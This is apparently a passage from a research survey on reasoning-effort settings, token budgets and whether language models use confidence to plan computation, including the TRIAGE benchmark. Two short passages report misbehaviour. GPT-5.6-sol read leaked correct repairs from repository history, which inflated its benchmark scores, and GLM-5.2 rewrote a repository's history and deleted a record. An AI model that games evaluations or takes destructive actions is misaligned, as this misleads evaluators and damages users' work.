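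Longer reasoning accounts for only part of the increase in cost. GPT-5.6-sol made 14.7 calls per repair at low effort and 28.4 at extra high effort, so it reread its conversation more often. Input charges rose by $0.43, from $0.17 to $0.60, which is more than two fifths of the total increase.

Turning reasoning off can increase the total cost for the same reason. On one set of tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every reasoning level, it made 21.5 calls with reasoning disabled and 5.4 at low effort, and the run with reasoning disabled cost 4.6 times as much. A setting that controls the reasoning within each call doesn't necessarily control the total cost.

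To see how agents used the extra computation, Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps in a sample of runs. The agents did more checking at higher effort, even on tasks they passed at both the lowest and highest settings. In Sonnet 5's own Terminal-Bench runs, the number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it passed at both settings, but only from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. Most of the additional checking was therefore on tasks that the model already passed at the lowest effort.

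For at least one model, GPT-5.6-sol, much of the apparent benefit of extra effort came from finding existing answers. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment includes each repository's history, which can contain the correct repair. GPT-5.6-sol read that repair on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 percent at extra high, and its success rate rose from 61.4 to 77.3 percent. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, it solved 59.1 percent at both settings. However, a test of only 44 tasks could easily miss a real benefit, and several other models still did better at their highest effort setting.

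### Successes lost at a higher setting

Sun and colleagues found that a model at a higher effort level often fails some tasks that it solved at a lower one. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to extra high effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73. All eight models failed at least one Terminal-Bench task at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest.

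A higher total score can hide failures on questions that a model solved with less effort. Inkling solved 16 more GPQA questions at medium effort than at low effort, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. At medium effort it solved 21 questions that it had missed at low effort, but it failed all four attempts on five that it had previously solved.

The researchers caution that these reversals occur at rates comparable to chance, and they don't claim that higher effort made any particular task harder. A model with a 50 percent chance of solving a task at either effort setting will succeed at the lower one and fail at the higher one a quarter of the time. If 26 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks had such odds and the rest never changed, about 13 results would differ between two settings, the number that differed for GPT-5.6-sol. If the two settings were equally good, a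 split of those 13 results at least as uneven as eight to five would occur 58 percent of the time.

Repeating the runs does not fully separate real losses from chance. Sun and colleagues also analysed published results for five of the models on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks with four runs at each setting. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting failed. Every model still lost at least one task with each increase in setting, and Claude Sonnet 5 gained seven and lost twelve between high and extra high. But if a model has a 20 percent chance of solving a task on each run at both settings, there is a 24 percent chance that the task will be counted as lost.

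Benchmark limits may also explain some losses. Terminal-Bench ends each run after a fixed time, and SWE-Bench Pro counts any run that costs more than $5 as a failure. Both rules penalize longer runs even if the reasoning is no worse. In a few cases, though, the longer run did something harmful. At maximum effort, GLM-5.2 failed a task it had passed at lower effort, because it rewrote a repository's history and removed a record that the test required.

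The training recipes give no reason to expect that a model will solve every problem at a higher effort setting that it solves at a lower one. Sun and colleagues point out that rewards based on length don't guarantee that a higher setting will do at least as well on each problem. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's training, the reward compares answers only with others at the same effort value, so nothing directly penalises the model for failing at effort 100 on a problem it solves at effort 50.

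### A multiplier rather than a ceiling

Sun and colleagues conclude that effort works more like a fixed multiplier on computation than like a ceiling under which the model adjusts its computation to a task's difficulty. Suppose an easy task needs 800 tokens. Raising a ceiling from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens would change nothing, because the model would still stop at 800. With a multiplier, a setting that doubles the length of hard answers would also roughly double this one, to 1,600 tokens.

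The main evidence that a higher effort setting lengthens answers by a fixed factor comes from tasks that each model solved at every setting. It therefore doesn't show whether answers to hard tasks grow by the same factor as answers to easy ones. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash provides some evidence on this. Between efforts of 25 and 100, its answers became 2.5 times as long on AIME and 3 times as long on MathArena Apex, where they were already six times longer to begin with. The model adjusts its length to the problem, and the effort setting scales that length by a similar factor in both cases. But the factor differs widely between models and kinds of task, so "fixed" is too strong as a general description.

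Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025) observed that a user would have to know a problem's difficulty to choose a sensible number of tokens, so they trained models to use a requested fraction of the tokens they would usually use on that problem. The user no longer has to predict the difficulty, but has no guarantee about the total number of tokens.

When the penalty per token falls, a model should reason somewhat longer even on easy tasks. Suppose the chance of failing a problem after *ℓ* tokens of reasoning is *e*^(−*ℓ*/*s*), where *s* is 200 for an easy problem and 2,000 for a hard one. A correct answer earns 1 point, and the penalty per token falls from 0.0001 to 0.00001 points. The best stopping points are then as follows.

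| | Tokens at the higher price | Tokens at the lower price | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 782 | 1,243 | 2% → 0.2% |
| Hard problem | 3,219 | 7,824 | 20% → 2% |

The ideal model writes 1.6 times as much on the easy problem when tokens become cheaper, because a little more certainty is now worth the extra tokens. Those tokens would look entirely wasted to a user who checked only the easy problems that came out right both times. Sun and colleagues' comparison has the same limitation, since it leaves out every task that the model solved only with the extra tokens. The comparison does establish that a high setting is a poor substitute for a budget. To use few tokens on an easy problem, a planner has to select a lower setting, which requires recognising in advance that the problem is easy.

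## Whether self-assessment changes how much a model spends

Predicting that a problem will be easy saves tokens only if the model then reasons less. Models can often predict their success better than chance, and many can adjust the length of their reasoning on request, but neither ability shows that the prediction determines how long they reason. Few experiments test this directly. More test the related question of whether a model's confidence affects its decision to answer at all.

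### Confidence and the length of reasoning

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, gave nine models 100 problems involving text, code and images. Before each problem, the model rated from 0 to 1 how strongly it felt it knew the answer, and the prompt forbade any calculation. It then solved the problem and scored its confidence in the result.

Most of the advance scores were somewhat predictive of whether the answer would be correct. Their AUROC was 0.82 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.72 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only 0.53 for Gemma 4, which is close to guessing. Scores given after the answer usually followed correctness more closely. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores were also well calibrated, which the researchers defined as a calibration error of at most 0.15.

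The researchers then compared how much each model wrote on the 30 percent of problems it was least confident about and the 30 percent it was most confident about. Claude models mostly wrote less when they were confident, while several open-weight models wrote more. Cao and colleagues conclude that models have useful confidence signals but do not reliably use them to decide how much to reason.

This comparison can't settle the question. Models tend to write more on hard problems even without planning to, and hard problems also lower their confidence, so length can correlate with confidence without depending on it. This may explain the Claude models' pattern.

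Length can also depend on confidence without a correlation between them. A model should stop early if its confidence is very high, but also if it predicts failure however long it works. Suppose a model uses 500 tokens when its forecast is 5 or 95 percent, and 3,000 when it is 50 percent. The forecast determines the length, yet the correlation between them is zero, and the most and least confident problems get the same number of tokens. The open-weight models' pattern could partly reflect such a policy, since the problems were hard for most of them. With only 30 problems in each group, a few very long answers could also reverse the result for a single model.

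To separate these explanations, researchers have to either change the forecast while keeping the problem the same, as psychologists have done with people, or let the model choose how much computation to use.

### Letting the model choose its effort

Sun and colleagues showed each model a task from Terminal-Bench and a list of effort levels, and asked it to choose the lowest level at which it would still solve the task. They explained in the prompt that more thinking takes time and costs money, that it often determines whether a model solves a hard task, and that it is wasted on easy ones. The model had to name a level without explaining its choice or starting the task.

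The seven models compared had no consistent advantage over choosing a level at random. In an additional test on SWE-Bench Pro, Kimi K3's choices led to the same 79.5 percent success rate as random ones and cost 3.1 percent less. The cost of asking a model to choose doesn't explain the poor result, because about 12,000 choices cost $44 in total, less than half a cent each.

Choosing an effort level takes more than a forecast of success. Suppose a solved task is worth *V* dollars. Low effort succeeds with probability *p_L* and costs *c_L*, and high effort succeeds with probability *p_H* and costs *c_H*. High effort is worth buying only if

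$$V\,(p_H-p_L)>c_H-c_L$$

If solving a task is worth $10 and high effort costs $1 more than low effort, high effort is worth choosing only if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. A model should choose low effort if its chances with low and high effort are 95 and 97 percent, or 5 and 7 percent, but high effort if they are 40 and 80 percent. It therefore has to predict how much the extra computation will raise its chance of success. Brown and colleagues' networks predicted something like this from a small model's activations, but in most tests of stated forecasts, the model gives only its chance of success on one attempt.

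A model that chooses no better than random may therefore be ignoring its forecasts or following bad ones. Sun and colleagues can't tell which, because they didn't ask for a forecast along with the choice. Their result does show that the models' judgments were not a useful guide to effort in this experiment. Every model with a low-effort setting used it when making the choice, so the models might do better with more time to consider. The study could also have missed a small advantage, since it had 89 tasks and ran each one once per level.

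The researchers also calculated how an oracle would perform if it saw all the results and then picked the successful run that used the least computation for each task. The gap between the models and this oracle overstates what better self-assessment could achieve, because the oracle also benefits from luck. If a task has a 50 percent chance of success at each of four levels, the oracle finds a success 94 percent of the time, but no forecast could raise the chance above 50 percent.

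### Retrying after a failure

A planner can avoid the forecast by making a low-effort attempt first. Sun and colleagues tested a rule called naïve laddering, which starts at the lowest reasoning effort and starts over at the highest only if an outside check finds that the first attempt failed. The rule lowered the median model's cost by 25.3 percent on AIME, 41.5 percent on GPQA and 15.5 percent on the version of SWE-Bench Pro without the leaked repairs, compared with always using the highest effort. These figures include the cost of both attempts when the model retried.

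On Terminal-Bench, the rule raised the success rate of all eight models but lowered the cost for only four. The table shows three of those four.

| | Success at highest effort (%) | Success with the retry rule (%) | Change in cost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 83.0 | 88.6 | −17.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.1 | 83.0 | −8.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.0 | 84.3 | −30.5 |

For the other four models, costs rose by between 8.2 percent for GPT-5.6-luna and 88.3 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

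Whether the rule saves money depends on how often the low-effort attempt works. If low effort solves a share *p* of the tasks and high effort costs about the same on every task, the average cost is *c_L* + (1 − *p*)*c_H*, where *c_L* and *c_H* are the average costs of a low-effort and a high-effort attempt. This is less than *c_H* only when *c_L* is less than *p c_H*. If a low-effort attempt costs a third as much as a high-effort one, the rule saves money only when low effort solves more than a third of the tasks.

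The higher success rates follow from the method. Sun and colleagues combined existing runs instead of making new ones and counted a task as solved if either run had solved it, so the rule could not do worse than the high-effort run alone. To find out how much of the gain came from having a second attempt, they used recorded runs from DeepSWE. GPT-5.6-sol solved 59.6 percent of the tasks with up to two low-effort attempts, at an average cost of $1.69. A low-effort attempt followed by a high-effort retry solved 76.8 percent for $3.80, and up to two high-effort attempts solved 79.9 percent for $6.04. The rule achieved most of the benefit of two high-effort attempts at 63 percent of the cost.

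The benchmark's grader does the monitoring that the retry decision depends on, and many real tasks have no such check. Cao and colleagues built a system that uses the model's own confidence instead, but the software still decides when to retry.

### Delegating and abstaining

There is better evidence that confidence affects whether a model answers. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, models' choices to answer or delegate were only weakly linked to their results on an earlier test. That weak link can understate how closely a model follows its confidence, because confidence is an imperfect guide to correctness. The probability models assigned to their preferred answers on the earlier test separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.75. A model that followed this signal closely would still choose to answer many questions it would get wrong.

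Ackerman therefore also compared the choices with the entropy of the model's earlier answer probabilities, which measures how undecided it was between the options. The partial correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, compared with at most 0.3 for correctness. Models also delegated more often to more accurate teammates, so their choices depended partly on how good the alternative was. But according to Ackerman's conference summary, they relied heavily on surface signs of difficulty, sometimes instead of any internal signal. The statistical controls can't remove every such sign, so even the higher correlation doesn't prove that confidence caused the choice.

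In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had four models answer 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions, then gave them the same questions with an option to abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second far better than question difficulty or topic did. To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers tried to change it in one model, Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained less when they steered its activations towards those it had on high-confidence questions, and more when they steered them in the opposite direction.

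To find the steering direction, the researchers ranked questions by the gap between the probability of the model's best answer and the probability of abstaining. The direction may therefore contain an inclination to abstain as well as an estimate of being right. Changing either would change how often the model abstains, so the result doesn't establish that the estimate caused the change. The difficulty of the questions can't explain it, because the experiment kept the questions the same.

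Kumaran and colleagues also found that stated confidence helped predict whether a model would abstain, even after they accounted for the answer probabilities, but it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports the same pattern using a similar two-stage test. A model may therefore act on its confidence and still spend its budget badly, because that confidence is partly mistaken.

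Good control also has to respond to what is at stake. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost *λ* points and abstaining earned nothing. With confidence *c*, answering is worthwhile when

$$c-(1-c)\lambda\ge 0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad c\ge\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A model should therefore need 50 percent confidence to answer when the penalty is 1 point, 91 percent when it is 10 and 99 percent when it is 100. But the models hardly changed how often they abstained as the penalty rose. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

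The researchers then applied the formula themselves, using the models' stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's average score from −0.52 to −0.17 at penalties of 10 or more, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten models improved but still scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining from every question. The improvement shows that the models answered too often, but it doesn't show that their confidence was a good guide to which questions to skip.

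These results are compatible with those of Kumaran and colleagues, whose prompt urged models to play safe and, in a later phase, stated the confidence threshold. The models adjusted their abstentions to that threshold. Models may be able to apply a threshold they are given but not work out the right one from a penalty. A model on a token budget similarly has to work out how promising a problem must be to justify the tokens.

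### Withdrawing an answer or asking for a hint

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested 20 models on 524 questions covering six areas, such as learning, attention and social reasoning. In five of the areas, the model answered and then chose whether to keep or withdraw the answer, and whether to bet that it was correct. The main measure was

$$\Delta=P(\text{withdraw}\mid\text{wrong})-P(\text{withdraw}\mid\text{right})$$

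A model that withdraws 50 percent of its wrong answers and 10 percent of its right ones scores 40 points. A model that keeps all its answers or withdraws them all scores 0.

Eight models averaged at least 15 points, the level Cacioli counts as selective. Five others, four of them Gemini models, kept at least 95 percent of their answers overall and scored near zero. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90 percent of its answers, although nearly all of them were right in the four areas scored for accuracy. Models that answered more accurately were not generally better at withdrawing their wrong answers.

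Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest average, 39.4 points, but this depends heavily on one set of 88 questions about comparing magnitudes. Sonnet scored 93 points on that set, where it made only two mistakes and withdrew both, along with about six of its 86 right answers. Without that set, its average would be 26 points.

The sixth area tested decisions made before answering, which matter more for a budget. On each of 72 questions, a model could answer directly for full credit if correct, ask for a hint and earn half credit, or decline and earn a quarter. Cacioli compared the share of questions each model answered directly with how selectively it withdrew answers in the other five areas. The correlation was 0.17, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.57. The interval is consistent with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a fairly strong positive one, and Cacioli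 agrees that the result doesn't show the two abilities are independent.

The main problem is that the share of direct answers doesn't measure how well a model regulates itself, and a larger sample would not solve it. Two models would have the same share if each asked for ten hints, even if one asked on the ten questions it would get wrong and the other on ten it would get right. Cacioli relies more on individual models, such as Sonnet 4.6, which was the most selective about withdrawing answers but answered 71 of the 72 questions directly. However, Sonnet scored 0.91, so it got about 65 of those 71 right. Asking for hints on the other six would have earned it at most 3 more points out of 72. It had little reason to ask for help, so its behaviour is weak evidence that it can't regulate itself in advance.

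### Telling models their own record

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested whether models act on information about their weaknesses. It measured 16 models on 5,000 questions in eight domains and counted a domain as weak if the model's accuracy there was below its own median. The models then received 597 agent tasks, each with two parts that needed different skills. They could do a part themselves, use a tool or, in some versions, pass it on. A confident failure was a part in a weak domain that the model did itself and got wrong.

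| Condition | Confident failures (% of parts in weak domains) |
|---|---|
| The model receives no information about its record | 60.0 |
| It sees its own scores | 60.5 |
| It sees its scores and instructions for acting on them | 51.4 |
| Outside software enforces limits based on the scores | 14.3 |

Wang emphasises a 76 percent reduction in confident failures between the first and last conditions, although a comparison table in the same paper gives 62 percent. We can learn little about the models from the last condition, whichever figure is correct, because the software stops them from acting alone in their weak domains. This necessarily reduces confident failures, and software that never let a model act alone would eliminate them. Of the tasks that the software took away, 38.7 percent were ones the model would not have failed.

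The first two conditions are more informative about the models, but they test how models use a supplied record rather than their own forecasts. A domain average is also a poor guide to a particular question. In the third condition, failures fell by 9 percentage points, which shows that instructions can change behaviour. The measure counts only weak domains, so the models may have become more careful only there or more cautious everywhere. Twenty people who took the same tests had no confident failures, but they answered nearly all the underlying questions correctly, so they had few mistakes to avoid.

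### Budgets without a reason to save

One test did concern an agent's spending. In Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*, GPT-5.4 worked on software repairs with an initial budget of 50,000 tokens. Ramp sells spend-management software, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that companies need outside controls. In more than 14,000 messages from several families of models, the agents never mentioned the running token count shown in their prompts and never used a tool for requesting more budget. When Ramp forced a decision at the limit, the agent approved more spending 97 percent of the time if approval was the default and 79 percent if the prompt presented the choices neutrally.

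The difference between 97 and 79 percent suggests that the wording affected the decision regardless of the state of the work. The high approval rates are still reasonable, because refusing more tokens ended the task unfinished and the agent gained nothing by saving them. Even an agent that thought it had only a 5 percent chance of success would do best to continue.

Ramp also asked six separate models to decide whether the agent should continue, this time with half a point for stopping and one point for continuing if the agent would succeed. When the models saw only the task and the state of the work, their accuracy ranged from 49 to 67 percent, while always giving the same answer would have scored 50 percent. When the prompt also included the correct probability of success for the task, all six made the right choice every time. The models could therefore use a good forecast when the scoring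 rewarded it, but couldn't produce one themselves. *MIRROR* gives the opposite explanation, placing the weakness in control rather than monitoring.

### No link, a weak link or an unused one

A model's self-assessment is probably linked to its decisions about whether to answer. Models delegate more when they are undecided, some withdraw wrong answers much more often than right ones, and changing Gemma's internal state changed how often it abstained. The link is weak in most models and may depend on signs of difficulty visible to any reader of the question, but newer models did better in the Delegate Game.

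All of these experiments are consistent with self-assessment having no effect on how much a model computes. Self-routing, the most direct test, showed no consistent benefit. This is fairly strong evidence that developers can't expect good results from simply asking a model to choose its effort. It is weaker evidence that self-assessment has no effect, because a model that acts on its own poor forecasts can also make choices that look random.

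Some models may have a link between their confidence and their decisions that these tests do not reveal. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* trained Llama-3.1-8B on the Delegate Game, using only labels for whether to answer or delegate. The training also made the model's stated confidence match its uncertainty better on a separate task. This suggests that the two behaviours draw on a shared signal, although the training may have strengthened the signal itself as well as the model's use of it. However, the instruction that Wang and colleagues added did not help, which suggests that models need more than a reminder to consult their confidence.

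A missing incentive is a more plausible explanation for some of the failures. If a model isn't rewarded for leaving tokens unused, it gains nothing by adjusting its token use to its forecasts, however accurate they are. Dividing one budget among several problems creates an incentive, because tokens saved on one problem can be used on another.

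## Planning a shared budget across many problems

Liu and colleagues conclude in their survey that language models can't yet reason well about dividing limited effort among several problems. TRIAGE, which Al Nazi and Roy Dipta released in May 2026 and revised that November, tests whether a model can plan this division before starting.

### How TRIAGE scores a plan

The researchers separate solving from planning:

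1. The model attempts every problem once, each in its own session. The researchers record whether it succeeded and how many output tokens it used. These attempts are the reference runs.
2. They divide the problems into pools of about 30. Each pool's budget is 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of what the model's reference runs on that pool cost in total.
3. The model reads all the problems in a pool and the budget, but not the reference results. It writes a single plan, which lists the problems it wants to attempt, in order, with a number of tokens for each.
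4. The researchers score the plan against the reference runs, without having the model solve anything again.

A wordy model gets a larger budget than a concise one, so both are equally short of tokens relative to what they normally use. Every problem is worth one point, because unequal points could have revealed which problems were hard.

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta score each plan in two ways. Advisory scoring ignores the token allocations. The researchers go down the plan's list of problems, subtract the tokens that each problem's reference run used from the budget, and stop at the first problem that the remaining budget can't cover. Enforced scoring subtracts each problem's whole allocation instead, and a problem earns a point only if its reference run solved it within that allocation.

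They then compare the plan's points with those of an oracle that knows every reference result. If *y_i* is 1 for a solved problem and 0 for a failed one, *c_i* is its cost, *B* is the budget and *x_i* is 1 for a problem the oracle attempts, its score is

$$V_{\text{oracle}}=\max_{x\in\{0,1\}^n}\sum_i y_i x_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i c_i x_i\le B$$

This is the knapsack problem, with tokens as weight and points as value. Because every problem is worth the same number of points, the oracle can take the solved problems in order of token count, starting with the lowest, until the next one would exceed the budget.

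At the other end of the scale is random ordering, the average advisory score of 1,000 shuffled lists of the whole pool. Triage efficiency places the plan between the two, while normalized regret is the share of the oracle's points that the plan missed:

$$\eta=\frac{V_{\text{plan}}-V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{oracle}}-V_{\text{random}}},\qquad \tilde R=\frac{V_{\text{oracle}}-V_{\text{plan}}}{V_{\text{oracle}}}$$

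An efficiency of 1 matches the oracle, 0 matches random ordering, and a negative value is worse than random ordering.

### A five-problem example

Suppose a model solved problems A, B and C in its reference runs, using 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. It failed D after 4,000 tokens and E after 2,000. The total is 12,000 tokens, and the budget is half of that, 6,000. The model leaves out E and submits the following plan.

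| Problem, in planned order | Reference run | Allocation | Advisory scoring | Enforced scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Solved, 1,000 | 500 | 1 point, 5,000 tokens left | No point, allocation too small |
| B | Solved, 2,000 | 2,500 | 1 point, 3,000 tokens left | 1 point |
| D | Failed, 4,000 | 2,000 | Costs more than remains, scoring stops | No point |
| C | Solved, 3,000 | 1,000 | Not reached | No point, allocation too small |
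| Total | | 6,000 | 2 points | 1 point |

The oracle attempts A, B and C, which use exactly 6,000 tokens, and earns 3 points. In a random ordering of all five problems, the budget covers A half the time, B in 7 orderings out of 15 and C in 5 out of 12. Those chances add up to 83/60, or about 1.38 points. The plan's efficiency is therefore

$$\eta_{\text{advisory}}=\frac{2-1.38}{3-1.38}\approx 0.38,\qquad \eta_{\text{enforced}}=\frac{1-1.38}{3-1.38}\approx -0.24$$

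Its regret is one third under advisory scoring and two thirds under enforced scoring.

The plan has two mistakes. Putting D ahead of C loses a point under both methods, because the model could have earned all 3 points by leaving D out and giving the others enough tokens. Giving A only 500 tokens lowers the score only when the allocations count.

### Results for 30 configurations

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested 20 models, ten of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 30 configurations. The 1,299 problems came from the AIME mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond, the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

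When the budget was half the reference cost, mean efficiency was 0.10 under advisory scoring, with plans missing 50 percent of the oracle's points. Under enforced scoring, mean efficiency was −0.60 and plans missed 88 percent of the points. Advisory scores were higher than enforced scores in 118 of the 120 combinations of configuration and benchmark. The averages cover up to three plans per configuration. The gap between the two scores hardly changed between planning rounds.

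An average of 0.10 is barely better than shuffling the problems, but some models did much better on some benchmarks. The table gives advisory and enforced efficiency for five configurations, using one plan per pool at half budget.

| | AIME | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1, extended | 0.57 / −1.01 | 0.72 / −1.02 | 0.93 / −0.29 | 0.32 / −0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | 0.54 / 0.07 | 0.10 / 0.07 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.70 / 0.28 |
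| Claude Haiku 4.5, standard | −0.20 / −0.73 | 0.21 / −0.44 | 0.33 / −0.62 | 0.37 / 0.23 |
| GPT-5 Mini, extended | −0.02 / −0.53 | 0.21 / −0.56 | −0.44 / −0.64 | 0.28 / −0.62 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B, standard | −0.47 / −0.96 | −0.16 / −0.80 | −0.96 / −0.96 | 0.06 / −0.35 |

GLM 5.1 chose and ordered programming problems almost as well as the oracle, but it would have lost most of the resulting points if its token allocations had been enforced. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning had a positive score on all four benchmarks under enforcement.

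The lowest possible score, for a plan that earns nothing, is −*V*_random/(*V*_oracle − *V*_random), which is −0.86 in the five-problem example. At half budget, random ordering earns roughly half as much as the oracle, so the minimum is usually close to −1. Qwen 3.5 4B's −0.96 on LiveCodeBench therefore probably means that its plans earned no points. The minimum falls as the budget grows, to nearly −3 at 75 percent, because random ordering gets closer to the oracle. A lower efficiency at a larger budget therefore doesn't mean that the model planned worse, and regret is better for comparing budgets.

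Extended reasoning usually made models more accurate but did not consistently improve their plans. Claude Haiku 4.5's advisory efficiency on HLE rose from 0.37 to 0.77 with extended reasoning, while DeepSeek V3's on LiveCodeBench fell from 0.37 to −0.69. In one family, the standard Qwen 3.5 models that use all their parameters for every token, advisory efficiency rose on every benchmark as size increased from 4 to 9 to 27 billion parameters.

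The full budget is enough to repeat every reference run, so a plan that listed every problem, in any order, would earn all the available points under advisory scoring. The models' plans still missed 29 percent of those points. The models can only have lost them by leaving out problems they had solved.

### Allocations that are too small

Most of the loss under enforced scoring came from giving problems too few tokens. In the half-budget plans, 80 percent of the selected problems received fewer tokens than their reference runs had used, by a median factor of four. Ordinary variation between runs is far too small to explain this gap. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta repeated the reference runs, the number of tokens used on a problem had a standard deviation of 13 percent of its mean.

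The models also selected about 69 percent of the problems in a pool, although the budget covered only half the computation needed for the whole pool. If the selected problems needed an average amount of computation, dividing the whole budget in proportion to need would have given each one about 72 percent of what it required. The actual allocations were typically much lower, which suggests that models left a large part of the budget unassigned or gave far too much to a few problems. Under enforced scoring, even a problem given 72 percent of the computation it needs earns nothing, so a better plan would have dropped some problems and given the rest all they needed.

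To separate bad allocations from bad choices of problem, the researchers kept each model's selection, order and total budget, and replaced only the allocations.

| Allocation rule | Mean efficiency | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own allocations | −0.57 | 0 |
| Equal split among the selected problems | −0.13 | 57 |
| Reference cost plus 20 percent | 0.12 | 89 |
| No enforcement (advisory scoring) | 0.21 | 100 |

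These averages differ a little from the main results, partly because they leave out empty plans. The third rule relies on how much computation each problem takes, which no planner could know. The equal split is a more informative comparison because it requires no knowledge of the problems. Dividing the budget according to the models' own estimates worked much worse than dividing it equally, although part of the equal split's advantage may come from assigning the entire budget.

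An equal split is not always better. In the five-problem example, it would give each selected problem 1,500 tokens, which is enough for A but not for B, so the plan would still earn 1 point. Giving each one its reference token count plus 20 percent would cover A and B before the tokens for D ran out, so the plan would again earn the 2 points it earns under advisory scoring.

The plans did contain some information about which problems the models could solve. Under advisory scoring, the models had solved about 40 percent of the problems their plans reached, compared with 26 percent of those the plans left out. Part of this gap may come from differences between configurations, since the figures pool models of very different ability.

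### Problems the model had already solved

A model that accurately estimates how much computation each problem needs could still score low by choosing problems it can't solve. To rule this out, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta built each configuration's pools from problems it had solved in its reference runs. They asked ten configurations for new half-budget plans and got 71 usable ones.

Enforced efficiency was negative in 66 of the 71 pools. The plans budgeted too little for 79 percent of the selected problems, almost the same share as before, so the shortfall doesn't depend on unsolvable problems being in the pool.

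When every problem in the pool was solvable, the median enforced efficiency was −1.69, compared with −0.92 for the same configurations on ordinary pools. The lower score doesn't mean that they allocated tokens worse, because random ordering wastes no tokens on failures in a solvable pool and so comes closer to the oracle, which lowers the minimum score. The median allocation was 48 percent of the reference cost, which is poor but better than in the main experiment.

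The solved pools also isolate how well models rank problems by the computation they need, since the best order is then from least to most. The plans put the problem needing less computation first in 61.5 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. This gives a Kendall's tau of 0.23, a weak relationship. However, the models didn't know that all the problems were solvable, and may sometimes have put a problem needing more computation first because they were more confident of solving it.

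### Questions that have no answer

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta also mixed in unanswerable questions from AbstentionBench to see whether models would leave them out of their plans. They replaced 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of a pool of science questions, and gave the models the full reference budget. For each configuration they measured

$$J=D+C-1$$

*D* is the share of unanswerable questions that the plan omits, and *C* is the share of answerable ones that it includes. A model that includes every question or omits every question scores 0, and one that separates the two kinds perfectly scores 1.

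Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B without extended reasoning omitted 76 percent of the unanswerable questions, more than any other configuration, but it also omitted so many answerable ones that its *J* was only 0.20. Extended reasoning raised *J* for all ten models tested in both modes. Their average *J* rose from 0.14 to 0.45, and the average share of unanswerable questions they omitted rose from 26 to 47 percent.

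Across all 30 configurations, the models allocated 51 percent of their planned tokens to unanswerable questions. Such questions made up 62.5 percent of the total on average, so the models did only slightly better than an even split would have.

Extended reasoning helped in TRIAGE, which seems to contradict the AbstentionBench finding that training for reasoning made models abstain less, but the two studies used different tasks and comparisons. A planner is explicitly allowed to skip a question and can gain from doing so, whereas a model answering a single question has to say unprompted that there is no answer. TRIAGE also compared the same model with reasoning on and off, while AbstentionBench compared models before and after reasoning training.

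### Whether old runs are a fair test

Enforced scoring treats a problem that once took 4,000 tokens as unsolvable with 2,000. But a model told it has only 2,000 might write less and still get the answer right, and the score would then underrate the plan.

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta checked this with three models in standard mode. They asked each model to solve again the problems it had given tokens in its full-budget plan, and told it to finish within its own allocation. They did not cut off answers that ran over.

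| | Problems | Correct in reference run (%) | Correct when told its allocation (%) | Within allocation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,192 | 14.3 | 16.2 | 36.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,243 | 8.4 | 13.3 | 6.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 1,266 | 8.8 | 17.1 | 16.0 |

Accuracy is low partly because most of the problems came from Humanity's Last Exam. All three models got more problems right than before, so they didn't lose accuracy by trying to be brief. But they exceeded their allocations on 63 to 94 percent of the problems. Kimi got 165 problems right and stayed within its allocation on only about 75, so at least about 90 of its correct answers used more tokens than it had allocated.

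Poor adherence here reflects poor planning as well as poor control, because many of the allocations were too small. A model that allots 300 tokens to a problem that needs 3,000 can't both solve it and keep to the plan. The experiment does show that telling the models to write less would not have kept them within their plans.

Telling GLM to keep to its allocation also exposed a weakness in the reference runs, because its accuracy on AIME rose from 10 percent to 61 percent. The researchers had limited standard-mode reference answers outside programming to 4,096 tokens, so GLM may have run out of tokens before reaching an answer on many of these problems. The planning prompt did not mention that limit, so a planner could lose points for selecting a problem it was able to solve. However, the limit can't explain why the allocations were too small, because cutting an answer short lowers its recorded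 token use.

This oracle benefits from luck, as does the one in Sun and colleagues' study of effort levels, so even a model with ideal self-knowledge would score below 1. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta ran each problem three times, and the results agreed in only 83 percent of cases.

### The baseline and the planner's instructions

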